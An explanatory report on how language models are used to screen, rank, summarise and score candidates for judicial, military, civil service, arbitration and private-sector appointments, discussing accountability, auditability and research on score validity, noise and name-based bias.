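# When a language model recommends and experts decide on appointments: responsibility, records and review

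## What is an appointment process, and what changes when a model recommends?

An appointment is the choice of a person for a job, a promotion, a public or judicial office, or a seat on a panel such as an arbitral tribunal, a private body that decides a dispute in place of a court. Employers, public bodies and arbitral institutions have started to use language models to help make this choice. A language model is software that engineers train on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Given a CV and an instruction, it can produce a score, a ranking or a written opinion of the candidate, but a panel or an official still makes the final decision. The hard questions are whether these people notice when the software is wrong, and who is responsible for the result if they do not.

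### The stages of an ordinary appointment

Most merit-based processes follow a similar order. The organisation sets the criteria before it sees any candidates, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a favourite. It advertises, and people apply. Someone then draws up a shortlist, usually from the written applications alone. A selection panel, the group that assesses candidates and advises on them, interviews those shortlisted, grades them against the criteria and writes a report. Then the appointing authority, the person or body with the legal power to make the appointment, decides. In a small firm, one manager may do all of this. Public bodies tend to divide the work among several people and record more of it.

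The Judicial Appointments Commission (JAC), which selects candidates for judicial posts in England and Wales, runs a long and unusually well-documented appointment process. Tom Cross, one of its commissioners, describes it in *Appointment on merit*. The courts service forecasts vacancies, often a year before anyone can apply for them. About four months before launch, the commission starts to design the exercise, and it tests the assessments on mock candidates. Applicants then submit a statement of their skills or suitability. The commission shortlists them without seeing their names, using either a sift of the written evidence or online tests. Shortlisted candidates attend a selection day, with a structured interview and usually a role-play or a set of situational questions. The panel grades the evidence from A (outstanding) to D (insufficient) and ranks the candidates in order of merit.

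Several steps remain between that ranking and an appointment. According to the commission's guide, *The judicial appointments system*, each panel has a judicial member and at least one lay member, and a lay member usually chairs it. The panel also considers evidence from two "independent assessors" whom the candidate has nominated. A committee of commissioners then decides whom to recommend, based on the panel's assessments, the results of character checks and, in some exercises, comments from someone who has held the office. The commission allows between 14 and 52 weeks from the closing date to this decision, depending on the kind of post and the number of vacancies.

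Such a process rejects most applications. The Judicial Appointments Commission's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives 5,801 applications and 917 selections across 34 exercises, so about five applications in six ended without a selection. Some of those may have been false rejections, in which the process screened out a suitable candidate. Such errors are rarely discovered unless someone looks for them, because nobody sees how a rejected candidate would have done the job.

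### Why one body recommends and another appoints

Until the reforms of 2005, the Lord Chancellor, a government minister, in practice chose almost every judge in England and Wales. That put judicial careers in the hands of one politician. Giving the whole power to an independent commission would have left nobody answerable to Parliament making the appointments, so Parliament split the work between the Judicial Appointments Commission (JAC) and senior officeholders. "The JAC recommends. It does not appoint," as Cross puts it. The Lord Chancellor, the Lady Chief Justice (the head of the judiciary) or the Senior President of Tribunals makes the decision, depending on the office.

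The commission that selects candidates has more control over the outcome than the authority that appoints them. *The Judicial Appointments Regulations 2013* (2013), as first made, give the appointing authority three options for most posts up to the High Court: accept the selection, reject it, or require the commission to reconsider it. The authority may reject a selection only if it considers the person unsuitable. It may require reconsideration only if it sees too little evidence that the person is suitable, or evidence that the person is not the best candidate on merit. It cannot put forward its own candidate. After a rejection, the commission selects again. At the third selection, the authority must accept the commission's choice unless it accepts someone whose selection it had earlier sent back for reconsideration.

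The regulations require reasons mainly when somebody disagrees. An authority must explain itself in writing if it rejects a selection or sends it back, but not if it accepts the selection. The commission must give reasons in its report if it has not followed a recommendation from the person it consulted. Agreeing without giving reasons may do little harm between experienced people who know one another's work, but it could matter more when the recommendation comes from software.

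In practice, the appointing authorities accepted every recommendation they had answered in 2025 to 2026, with four still outstanding, and the Judicial Appointments Commission also reports a 100% acceptance rate for the year before. The law allows refusal only on narrow grounds, and a panel and a committee have already examined each candidate, so even an authority that assesses every recommendation carefully could accept them all. An authority that approved recommendations without assessing them would have the same rate. An official's power to refuse is therefore weak evidence of how much of the choice someone else has already made.

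### How a language model turns a CV into a score

When a model takes part, a recommendation is any output that favours or disfavours a candidate, whether a score, a rank, a shortlist, a summary or a draft assessment. The deployer (the organisation that uses the system) combines an instruction, such as "rate this applicant from 1 to 10 against the criteria below", with the criteria and the CV in a single text. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into numbers. The model puts these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, using settings fixed during training, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Suppose that where the score belongs, the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "7", 0.3 to "8" and 0.2 to "6". Software that always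 picks the most likely token prints 7, but software that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities prints 8 about three times in ten for the same candidate and instruction. A deployer with access to the probabilities could also take their average, 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.1. A written assessment is produced in the same way, with more repetitions. Many current models generate working before they give an answer, and the score then depends on that working too.

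An older automated tool might apply a fixed scoring rule: two points for each year of relevant experience up to a maximum of ten, five points for a professional qualification, and a place on the shortlist at twelve. Anyone can read the rule, do the sum by hand and find the line that kept a candidate off the shortlist. But the rule is crude. A foreign qualification earns no points unless someone wrote a line for it, and a covering letter that explains a career break makes no difference.

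A model can respond to the letter and to the foreign qualification without anyone having planned for either, which is a good part of its appeal. But it has no fixed rule such as "five points for a qualification". The instruction states the criteria, while the model's calculations determine how much each one counts in a given case, and rewording the instruction or the CV can change the score even though the candidate is no better or worse. The JAC's A-to-D grades fall somewhere between a points system and a model. The scale is fixed, but panel members have to judge what counts as "strong" evidence, and a member who gives a B can tell the rest of the panel why.

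### Accountability, liability and auditability

That last point is about accountability, a word that people use loosely. Some scholars have stretched it to cover transparency, responsiveness and even courteous service, and on such a broad reading nobody can establish whether a given official is accountable. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens proposed a narrower definition, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or an organisation, and the forum is whoever can call the actor to account, such as a superior, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify what he or she did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

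Scholars disagree about whether the final element is necessary. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens is among those who disagree, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody imposes it, separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". He prefers the milder word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anybody but often secure redress. The Judicial Appointments and Conduct Ombudsman is a forum of this type. According to its *Annual Report 2025-26*, it hears candidates' complaints of poor administration by the JAC and can recommend an apology, a reconsideration, a change of procedure or compensation.

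Courts are another such forum, and a recent case shows that they can hold a body to account even when it only gives advice. *Court of Appeal hands down judgment in R(Thomas) v Judicial Appointments Commission*, from Old Square Chambers, recounts how the commission's committee considered negative comments about a serving district judge and found the judge not appointable, against the conclusion of its own selection panel. The judge went to court, and the Court of Appeal had to consider how the commission should in fairness handle such comments and what it should tell candidates about how it collects them. It held that the commission could lawfully rely to some extent on comments that its consultees had gathered from other people. The commission has since changed its procedure in response to the judgment and published its guidance to consultees. All of Bovens's elements are present here, and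 the commission had to explain its recommendation even though somebody else makes the appointment.

Liability is legal responsibility for harm or for a breach of the law, which a court or a regulator can enforce. It overlaps with accountability, since Bovens counts courts among the forums, but either can occur without the other. A minister who lawfully appoints an unsuitable candidate may have to answer for it in Parliament but owe no damages. An employer may pay to settle a discrimination claim and never explain how it decided to reject the applicant.

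Auditability is a property of the process. A decision is auditable if an outsider can reconstruct how the organisation reached it and test whether the steps were sound. Bovens does not discuss auditability, but his remarks on transparency also apply to it. He argues that openness gives a forum the information it needs but is not accountability, because it does not by itself lead any particular forum to scrutinise anything. Likewise, a complete log of a model's scores would not amount to accountability if no one had the standing to open it and ask questions. It is also a problem if a court or an ombudsman is ready to ask questions but there is no record from which anyone could answer.

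Two senses of accountability are also easily confused. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls one a virtue, a quality for which people praise an official or an organisation, and the other a mechanism, the arrangement between actor and forum. A supplier that advertises "accountable AI" is normally claiming the virtue, not offering the mechanism that a rejected candidate needs.

### An adviser that cannot bear consequences

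When a model takes the adviser's place, an official can still ask why a candidate scored 6 and get a fluent answer within seconds. But the model generates that answer as new text, in the same way as it generated the score, and the answer may or may not describe what led to the 6. Human advisers rationalise too. A panel member's stated reasons for a grade can be mistaken or self-serving, so the gap in quality between human and model explanations is probably smaller than people like to think.

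A panel member and a model differ much more in the consequences they can face. A panel member who ignores the criteria, or misleads a court about them, can lose the role, the respect of colleagues and, in some professions, the licence to practise. Knowing this gives panel members a reason to take care before anyone questions them, and Bovens treats such anticipation as part of what accountability achieves. A model has no post or property to lose and no duty to explain itself to a forum.

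If a model performs badly, the provider (the organisation that supplies the system) can retrain it, and the deployer can stop using it. These corrections may improve later recommendations more reliably than a reprimand improves a person, but they are decisions that people make about a tool. The provider or the deployer bears the consequences, and these are the parties that a court, a regulator or a parliament can summon.

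The JAC already takes this position with applicants. *The JAC's artificial intelligence (AI) guidance* allows candidates to use AI to tidy the structure and grammar of examples they have written themselves, but they remain "fully responsible for the accuracy and truthfulness" of whatever they submit. Candidates who breach the guidance can be disqualified and referred to their professional regulator. The guidance covers only candidates, but the commission has set up an internal working group to look for uses of AI across its own work.

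Responsibility is easy to assign when someone submits a document about their own career, but harder in selection, where a model may draft the shortlist, a panel may adjust it and an official may sign the result. An appointing authority that doubts a panel's ranking can call in the panel. If a model produced the ranking, the authority can call in only the people who chose the system, wrote the instruction and passed on the output. Unless one of them also assessed the candidate, they can defend their decision to rely on the model's score but not the score itself.

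## Which parts of the work go to the model, and which stay with the experts?

How much a model's score affects an appointment depends on where the organisation uses it in the process. It can use the score to reject applicants before anyone has opened their files, or show it to a panel that has already graded everybody. Organisations use models and other automated tools in five main ways. The tools screen applications, so that experts see only those that pass. They rank or suggest people for experts to choose from. They summarise evidence and draft the criteria that a panel will apply. Sometimes the experts score first and the model acts as a second reader. In one case, a government department used a chatbot to pick the people who would do the judging. The owners of these systems nearly always say that a human makes the final decision, which can be true in all five cases, but how much that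 human has seen by then varies a great deal.

### Screening: the experts see only the survivors

Suppose a post attracts 400 applicants, 20 of whom are suitable. A model shortlists 40 people for the selection panel, 17 of them suitable and 23 unsuitable. Even a perfect panel, which would remove all 23 and choose well from the rest, would never see the three suitable people among the 360 whom the model rejected, and it could not learn from the 40 files that they existed.

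The panel may also misjudge the model. It will notice that more than half of the shortlist is unsuitable, and may complain. The model's more serious error is rejecting 15% of the suitable people, which the panel won't discover unless somebody assesses the other 360 applicants.

Checking a random tenth of the rejected files would probably find none of the mistakes. Only three of the 360 files are mistakes, so a sample of 36 has about a 27% chance of including even one. Reading the files just below the cut-off would probably find more, but it would miss anyone whom the model had badly misread. Checking also uses up the time that the model was supposed to save. At ten minutes a file, reading all 400 applications takes about 67 hours and reading only the 40 above the cut-off takes less than seven, so the model saves 60 hours because nobody reads the other 360.

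An employer with one vacancy may reasonably accept losing three of the 20 suitable candidates, since 17 remain. A public body that must appoint the best candidate has more reason to worry, because if the model's misses are unrelated to how good the suitable candidates are, there is a 15% chance that the best of the 20 is among the three it missed.

In October 2025 US Army officials described a pilot of such a screen for the promotion of non-commissioned officers, the sergeants who lead enlisted soldiers. According to Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to 'augment' selection process*, the Army built its own algorithm, which scores evaluation reports and checks records for prerequisites such as schooling and job history. The officials' accounts do not describe it as a language model. MeriTalk reported that they called the system "naive" and said it ignores names, branches and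 ranks. Promotion boards now have to score thousands of records, and the Army wants to spare them those of soldiers with no realistic chance of promotion. Colonel Tom Malejko, the Army's chief talent analytics officer, said that people would take part in each step and could override the system's recommendations.

The Army has longer experience with a tool for officers that is not a language model. DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations* describes the tool as a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each a branching series of simple tests on the data. Malejko's team trained it on about 300,000 past evaluations and used it to decide which officers to invite to compete for battalion command. Malejko chose a fairly simple method so that people could see why a file received its score. The tool scored 96.4% of individual evaluations within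 half a point of the human score, and the whole exercise took less than 18 hours instead of up to eight weeks. A half-point difference matters more when many files lie close to the cut-off.

During one morning of the 18 hours, the Army's branches reviewed the list and could nominate people they thought the algorithm had overlooked. They made a little more than a dozen substitutions. Major General Hope Rampy told the October 2025 conference that in one year the algorithm left out military intelligence officers because of the wording their branch used in evaluation reports, and staff had to invite more than 30 people it had missed. By her account, retraining has since cut mistaken exclusions to fewer than five a year.

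The Army could correct these errors because the branches knew their own officers and could ask why a strong one was missing. A shortage of officers from a whole specialty is also easy to notice. A recruiter who has rejected 360 strangers doesn't know the candidates and has no such obvious gap to notice. Even in the Army, the count of mistaken exclusions includes only those that somebody noticed.

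### Ranking: the experts choose from a list

If the model ranks all 400 applicants instead of cutting the list, the three lost candidates might stand at 44th, 70th and 210th. The panel could find the first by reading a few more files, and no rule stops it from reading on to the others. But a panel with time for 40 files will probably stop at 40, and the ranking then screens out the rest. Experiments have examined the separate question of whether experts choose freely among the names they do read.

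Arbitration has made some use of ranked lists. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) gives parties to a dispute the names of possible arbitrators. Case managers used to find them by searching résumés for keywords and then reading each one. In 2024 the association introduced AAAi Panelist Search, which uses OpenAI software to convert the case manager's request and sections of the résumés into lists of more than 3,000 numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a request for experience with a football stadium also finds people who wrote "sports arena". The association calls this generative AI, but the matching step measures how close two texts are and does not write an opinion of anyone, so it is more like a search engine than a model that gives marks out of ten.

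The software highlights the passages that match, and case managers apply filters such as location and pay, read the résumés and decide whom to list. One manager said that the task now takes 10 to 15 minutes instead of 30 to 45. Staff also argued that the tool reduces favouritism, because a busy case manager tends to choose familiar names and the software does not. Several said that it had found arbitrators they would have missed. These comments come from the association's own staff in a promotional interview, with no figures on how the arbitrators performed, but the point about familiar names is fair, since shortlists made by people also leave out good candidates.

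A text-matching tool favours people who write detailed résumés. In *Selecting an Arbitrator in the Age of AI*, Esnou (2025) reports that a representative of the association's international division was asked how arbitrators should write their résumés so that its tool would pick up their skills. The representative said that the tool searches for related keywords and that the level of detail mattered more and more. Esnou warns that AI could also reinforce repeat appointments if the data favour people with the most visible records. He also describes a more ambitious product from the legal data company Jus Mundi, which would recommend arbitrators for a particular case. At the end of 2025 it was still in development, partly because the company had not settled the ethical questions about how to interpret the data.

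Some qualities of a good arbitrator hardly appear in the data. *Who Picks the Arbitrator* (De Palo and Lespérance, 2026) describes a mock hearing that Jus Mundi held with the dispute resolution firm JAMS. Nobody there disputed that tools can already rank arbitrators by past appointments, expertise, language and conflicts of interest, but the arbitrator Sarah Reynolds argued that metrics are poor measures of temperament and of the ability to command trust in a divided tribunal. Feng and Shen (2025), in *Selecting arbitrators by AI*, are otherwise hopeful about such tools but raise the same objection about emotional intelligence and interpersonal skill.

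Software can handle the measurable qualities and leave the rest to people only if a candidate with an excellent temperament and a thin record ranks high enough for someone to consider temperament. The mock tribunal therefore wanted the people who choose to have authority to add names from outside the list. That authority is most useful to someone who has another way of finding names, and AAA case managers still have their keyword search.

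A British government tool goes further than the AAA's, because a language model also writes the standard against which it compares people. DSIT's *Succession Select*, a public record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in December 2024, describes the tool, which searches the career profiles of about 500 senior civil servants in digital and data jobs. For a given vacancy, the model (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) first writes a description of the ideal career. A similarity search, much like the AAA's, then picks out a long list of broadly relevant profiles. The model compares these with the ideal and returns a shorter list, with the features that make each person a good match. The profiles it receives have no names, and the software restores them at the end.

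A team of talent specialists receives both lists, examines the people in detail and writes its own ordered shortlist with reasons. DSIT states that the team can run the search again with different requirements, ignore the suggestions or search the whole database by keyword. The team uses the tool only when an advertised job has attracted few applicants. The tool therefore adds potential candidates, and a civil servant whom the model overlooks misses an alert about the job but can still apply. Overlooking someone would do far more damage in the 400-applicant example.

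The weak point is the description of an ideal career. *Is it possible to build responsible AI tools in human resources?* (2025), by the Government Digital Service team that built the tool, explains that this description draws on the model's training data about typical job titles, skills and responsibilities. Someone who reached the same level by an unusual route may look like a poor match. In DSIT's tests with invented profiles, the tool found all the ones the testers expected. On real requests, its suggestions overlapped with the specialists' choices and included some people the specialists had not considered. Such tests can show that the model matches people to its ideal, but that ideal could still be too conventional.

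Clark (2025), in *Civil Servants*, a ministerial written answer to Parliament, called Succession Select a search tool that is "not a part of the SCS hiring process" (SCS is the Senior Civil Service), and said the government therefore had no need to consult the First Civil Service Commissioner. A further answer, Clark (2025), in *Senior Civil Servants*, added that the tool does not influence external appointment decisions and that the government had made no formal assessment of its effect on external recruitment. The model appoints nobody, but DSIT's record describes a service for departments filling openly advertised vacancies. Telling selected insiders about a vacancy can change who applies and whom an outside applicant has to beat.

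### Summarising and drafting: the experts work from the model's text

Officials tend to regard summaries as the safest use of a model because a summary doesn't rank anyone. In September 2026, the US government was about to try AI interviews on applicants to its Tech Force, which recruits private-sector technologists for two-year posts, according to CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say*. Software agents on a commercial platform, CodeSignal, would ask each applicant standard questions, then record and summarise the answers for hiring managers to evaluate. CBS News does not identify the model behind the agents. When the government launched the Tech Force, KTVZ reported that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel agency, would assess applicants first and leave final interviews and hiring decisions to the agencies.

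How much this leaves to the managers depends on how they use the recordings. A manager who watches the whole interview has roughly the evidence a human interviewer would have had, while one who reads only the summary sees just the parts the model selected and cannot tell whether it left out the best answer.

Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, defends such assistance in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. He argues that software that highlights the relevant lines of a résumé supports the decision without becoming the basis for it, provided that the official considers the whole package. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, formal guidance issued in August 2026, OPM's director sets a similar condition (Kupor, 2026). The guidance tells agencies to look at what actually justifies a decision, and warns that an official's formal approval does not settle the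 matter. The defence of summaries therefore assumes that busy officials will still consider the whole package when they already have a summary.

Interviews with recruiters give some reason to doubt it. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people in the United States who recruit staff and use generative AI, mostly recruiters and human resources managers, between September and December 2025. The interviews lasted about an hour each and covered eight sectors, from healthcare to publishing. They asked participants to reconstruct their most recent hire, so that they would describe what they had done as well as what they believed in general.

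The recruiters overwhelmingly felt that they were in control. One director of recruitment insisted that his organisation did not use AI for "real decisions in hiring". He also said that Google's Gemini transcribed his team's conversations with hiring managers, identified the themes, and generated the interview questions and the rubric for scoring candidates' answers, with little further work needed. Another recruiter pasted AI summaries of interviews into the file for the hiring manager, and said that people very rarely went back to the transcript. A third used an AI agent that approved about 15% of applicants, whom she could "almost blindly" move to interview. She still felt in control because she was the responsible one and the bot did what she told it. But she was describing responsibility rather than control, most of which she had handed to the agent, at least for the applicants it turned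 down.

Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of these decisions. Each task looked like low-level work to the person who delegated it, but together the tasks determined what the job required, what the interviewer asked, how many points an answer earned and which parts of the answer the hiring manager read. The director's own team used a generated rubric without checking it and ranked candidates inappropriately as a result. Item seven did not belong in the rubric and nobody had asked the candidates about it, but the team had not noticed it in the middle of the list. The mistake was in the scoring guide rather than in a recommendation about a candidate.

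The researchers sought out people who already used generative AI, and relied on their memories instead of observing any decisions. Three participants withheld details because of company policy. We cannot tell from the study how many candidates would have fared differently without the software, or whether they would have fared worse. In one case, AI probably corrected a human prejudice. A chief executive had not wanted to hire an applicant because a member of her team already knew the person, but she changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who then did well in a take-home test. The interviews do show that a recruiter can sincerely say "I decide" when software supplied nearly everything the decision was based on.

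The recruiters had not always chosen to work this way. Some had corporate targets for using AI, and several said that applicants' own use of it had brought in so many irrelevant applications that they were pushed towards automatic filters.

Under Kupor's federal guidance, agencies may use AI to draft job analyses, qualification requirements and interview questions, but must check them against the actual duties of the post before applying them to anybody. If an agency skips that check or fails to document it, it should treat the use as "high-impact", a category with stricter controls. Checking at this stage is sensible because an error in the criteria affects every candidate, and a specialist can read a page of criteria far more quickly than 400 applications.

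### Experts first, with the model as a second reader

The experts can also go first. The panel reads every application and records its grades before it sees the model's, then rereads any file where the two disagree. Suppose the panel alone would miss three of the 20 suitable applicants, the model alone would also miss three, and a second reading always corrects a mistake. If the misses are independent, the probability that both miss a given suitable applicant is 0.15 × 0.15, or 0.0225. Together they would miss an average of 0.45 of the 20 suitable applicants, compared with three for either alone.

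It is probably too optimistic to assume that the panel and the model make independent errors, because both read the same CV, and a badly written one may count against the candidate with both. If they always missed the same three people, the second reading would not find anyone the first had missed. The design also saves no reading time, since somebody still has to read 400 files and then go back to the disputed ones. Most organisations buy these tools to save time, which is probably why this design is hard to find in use.

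A group of AAA case managers began testing the association's arbitrator search tool in March 2024 by comparing its results with their own selections (AAA-ICDR, 2024). The association reported that the two aligned closely, and by the end of the summer most of the group were using the tool to help draw up lists. Close agreement is a reasonable ground for trusting a tool, although it doesn't show which selection was right when the two differed. It also tends to end the comparison, because case managers who start from the tool's results no longer produce an independent list.

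OPM's guidance describes a narrower kind of second reading. Before a final job offer, AI may check the case file for missing documents, inconsistencies and procedural errors. Kupor requires an official to certify the file even if the software flags nothing, and to check the source documents before acting on any flag that would remove a candidate. By this stage people have already made the selection and the software checks only the paperwork, so it will not help a good applicant whom the panel underrated.

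Surati and colleagues favour the same order, but their reason is that people lose skills they do not practise. One participant said of reading résumés by hand, "I'm not going to read that", and a junior recruiter worried she might become unable to do her job without ChatGPT. The researchers suggest employers require recruiters to explain their own reasoning before they see any automated content. An organisation could do this for a sample of applications and still keep most of the time saved by using the model. It would also learn how often its experts and its model disagree.

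### Choosing the people who judge

In June 2025, Satter and Pamuk reported for Reuters that a US State Department cable had announced that StateChat would help choose the members of the Foreign Service Selection Boards, the panels that recommend diplomats for promotion. Staff already used StateChat, an in-house chatbot built on technology from Palantir and Microsoft, to draft emails and analyse diplomatic cables. The chatbot would pick officers by their skill codes and grades, and the department would then screen the list for disciplinary and security problems. A spokesperson said that the evaluations themselves "will not be done by AI".

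These boards have great influence over diplomats' careers. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Foreign Service Promotions* (2024), about 20 boards a year assess more than 10,000 employees, of whom about 1,400 are promoted. Some employees must retire if they are not promoted within a set period. A board usually has three to five Foreign Service members and must also include a member of the public, so the department needs about 60 to 100 of its own people each year. In 2023, each board read between 150 and 583 files. An unsuitable board member could therefore affect hundreds of careers, although the other members would reduce the effect.

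Before StateChat, the department asked for volunteers and assigned them according to rules in its manual. The cable promised "unbiased selection" instead. An ordinary database query could match people by skill code and grade, but choosing is harder when more officers match than there are seats. Reuters' account of the cable gives no rule for choosing among officers who match equally well. A lottery would be fair and anyone could check it, while a chatbot's choice could change with the wording of the instruction, as a CV's score can.

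The law also requires the boards to include "a substantial number of women and members of minority groups". GAO found that the department had taken this to mean at least one woman on each board but had never written that definition down. The cable did not mention the requirement, and the American Foreign Service Association, which represents the diplomats, asked how the department planned to comply.

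The spokesperson's assurance may be accurate, since people would still read and rank every file. But a diplomat who missed promotion would find no score or summary from StateChat in their file, because the chatbot's recommendation was about who should read that file.

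## What kinds of mistake does a model make when it recommends people?

A panel can correct only the errors it can notice in a model's recommendations. Some are visible in a single file, such as a low score for someone who plainly has the required qualification. Others, such as a small advantage for one sex, appear only when someone compares hundreds of files, so a panel member who reads each one carefully may still miss them. Researchers usually look for errors by giving models pairs of CVs that differ in one known respect.

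### Choosing the better candidate

An employer first needs to know whether the score tracks suitability, a property psychologists call validity. This is hard to test, because nobody knows for certain which of two real applicants is better. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by creating pairs of CVs in which they knew which candidate was better. Starting from 186 real job advertisements, they used language models to write CVs that met every requirement. They then made weaker versions by deleting one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger ones by adding the same number of preferred qualifications. Nine models had to pick the better candidate in each pair or decline to choose.

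When three qualifications separated the candidates, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 were right at least 98% of the time. When only one qualification separated them, GPT-5 was right in 83% or 90% of pairs, depending on which model had written the CVs, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 87% or 93%. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, was right in 50% or 59%. In about nine in ten of its errors, GPT-5 failed to choose a candidate. A panel can deal with those cases by reading the two CVs itself, but a system that has to fill a shortlist can't decline to choose.

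Castleman and colleagues also gave the models pairs of equally qualified candidates whose CVs differed in wording and in hints of race and sex. GPT-5 correctly declined to choose in 98% of pairs for a software job but only 84% for a nursing job. Some models picked a winner and cited "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same.

Real shortlisting is harder than this test. In each unequal pair, one candidate had all the other's qualifications and more, whereas a panel often has to weigh one person's long experience against another's broader skills. GPT-5's accuracy for the software job fell from 94% to 87% on CVs adapted from real ones. The test also measures how well a model reads a CV, not how well it predicts who will do the job well. Larger and newer models generally did better, so current models may well beat these figures. They will probably still be weakest on close calls,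 which are common near a cut-off.

### One candidate, several scores

An assessor who is right on average can still give the same application different marks on different days. *Humanless Resources?*, published by the campaign group Privacy International on 9 July 2026, describes a test of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Talenteria confirmed it was using OpenAI models of the GPT-4 generation at the time. Manatal did not reply, and its scoring may not involve a language model.

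Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes how the group opened free trial accounts as an employer and posted ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. For each job, one staff member sent the same CV to all ten listings, then sent it ten times to a single listing. Both also applied with CVs that ChatGPT had written from their real work history and the job advertisement.

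Both platforms gave identical applications different scores. On Talenteria, the group set a rule that rejected anyone below 6 out of 10 and sent anyone between 6 and 9 to interview. The legal officer's ten applications used the same CV for the same job, but two scored below 6 and the rest above. The platform then misapplied the rule. It left those two applications unsorted, along with one that had scored 7. All the technologist's applications scored below 6, but the platform rejected only two of them, both with 2.83, even though others had exactly the same score. Whatever their cause, these errors affect the candidate, but they look more like a fault in the surrounding software than in the model.

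On Manatal, the same ChatGPT-written CV received scores of both 55% and 78% for the technologist job. When the testers added a language requirement to the legal officer job, naming the six official languages of the United Nations, the candidate's score rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no language skills. English is one of the six, which could justify some increase, but the platform did not explain its size.

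The ChatGPT CVs scored higher than the human ones on both platforms, even with blanks such as "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]" still in them. On Talenteria, the highest-scoring ChatGPT CV beat the lowest-scoring human one by 3.67 points, but comparing these extremes exaggerates the typical gap. Talenteria (2026) replied that it did not favour AI-written CVs as such, but that a CV closely tailored to the advertisement may score better because it contains more matching terms.

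Talenteria also offered a short-answer question that could disqualify an applicant. The technologist named three of the five expected programming languages and several others, and received one star out of four and "No match". Talenteria replied that these questions suit strict requirements such as a licence or the right to work, although the set-up page had not said so. The legal officer's scripted answers scored from 4.9 to 6.0 in video interviews with a synthetic interviewer. Part of that spread may come from the follow-up questions, because the software generated new ones each time and the testers gave a stock reply. The interviewer also stalled in some sessions and repeated questions in others.

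Privacy International ran this small test, with two people and two jobs, in January and February 2026. Talenteria has since moved to GPT-5 models, and it now draws more specific criteria from each job description and lets recruiters override a match score, which they could not do during the test. Talenteria gave no figures to show whether the scores now vary less.

How much a model's scores vary when it repeats an assessment depends on the system, and the variation can be small. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash three times on each of 172,800 pairings of a freelancer with a project. The score changed in only 2.48% of the pairings, and never by more than one point out of ten.

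A model may score the same facts differently depending on how an applicant presents them, even if it always gives identical text the same score. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each one's CV in five ways: as bullet points, as paragraphs, with padding, in AI-polished prose and with the garbling that occurs when software extracts text from a badly laid-out file. An automatic check removed any version that changed the facts. The models scored each CV separately. Depending on the model, a change of presentation altered which of two candidates scored higher, or whether they tied, in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B, the best at identifying stronger candidates, still changed 29.6% of its results.

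These were small, freely available models, mostly from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about a large commercial system. The count also includes ties that turned into narrow wins, which are less serious than reversals. But neither the applicant nor a panel that sees only the score can tell that a two-column layout may have lost the applicant an interview.

### What noise does at a cut-off

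Random variation in a model's scores causes the most harm near the pass mark. Suppose a model scores the same candidate many times, and the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 71 and a standard deviation of 4, so about two-thirds of them fall between 67 and 75. If the pass mark is 70, a quarter of a standard deviation below the average, the candidate fails about 40% of the time even though the average score is a pass. Someone who averages 69 passes about 40% of the time, while someone who averages 80 fails less than 1% of the time.

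An organisation that runs the model once sees one score, say 68, with no sign that another run might have produced 73. Averaging four independent runs would halve the standard deviation to 2 and reduce the candidate's chance of failing to about 31%, and averaging sixteen would reduce that chance to about 16%. It may be more sensible to have a person read every application that scores between 62 and 78, whether it passes or fails.

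Neither remedy helps when the average is wrong. If a model takes five points off for a foreign degree, a thousand runs will give the same wrong score, and people may find the consistency reassuring.

Changing the model can also have the same effect as moving the pass mark. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) describes an experiment in which several models judged the same résumés. Their verdicts agreed only to a limited extent, and GPT-5.1 gave the highest average marks for content, structure and language. If an employer set a pass mark of 70 with a stricter model and then switched to one that gives higher marks, more people would pass. If the switch happened partway through a recruitment round, early and late applicants would face different standards.

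### Names and other signs of identity

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them matched applications under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They wrote 24,024 pairs of profiles for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the United States. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name: one was common among Black Americans and the other among White Americans. They asked each model for a yes or no answer on whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

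The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points and, in a parallel test, men by 1.92. Human employers had favoured White names by 1.6 points in the field experiment on which Gao and colleagues based their design. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Most of the later models also favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by as much as 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender. The familiar finding that language models prefer White men therefore describes an early model. Several recent models favour Black names or women, which is no fairer to the candidates they disadvantage.

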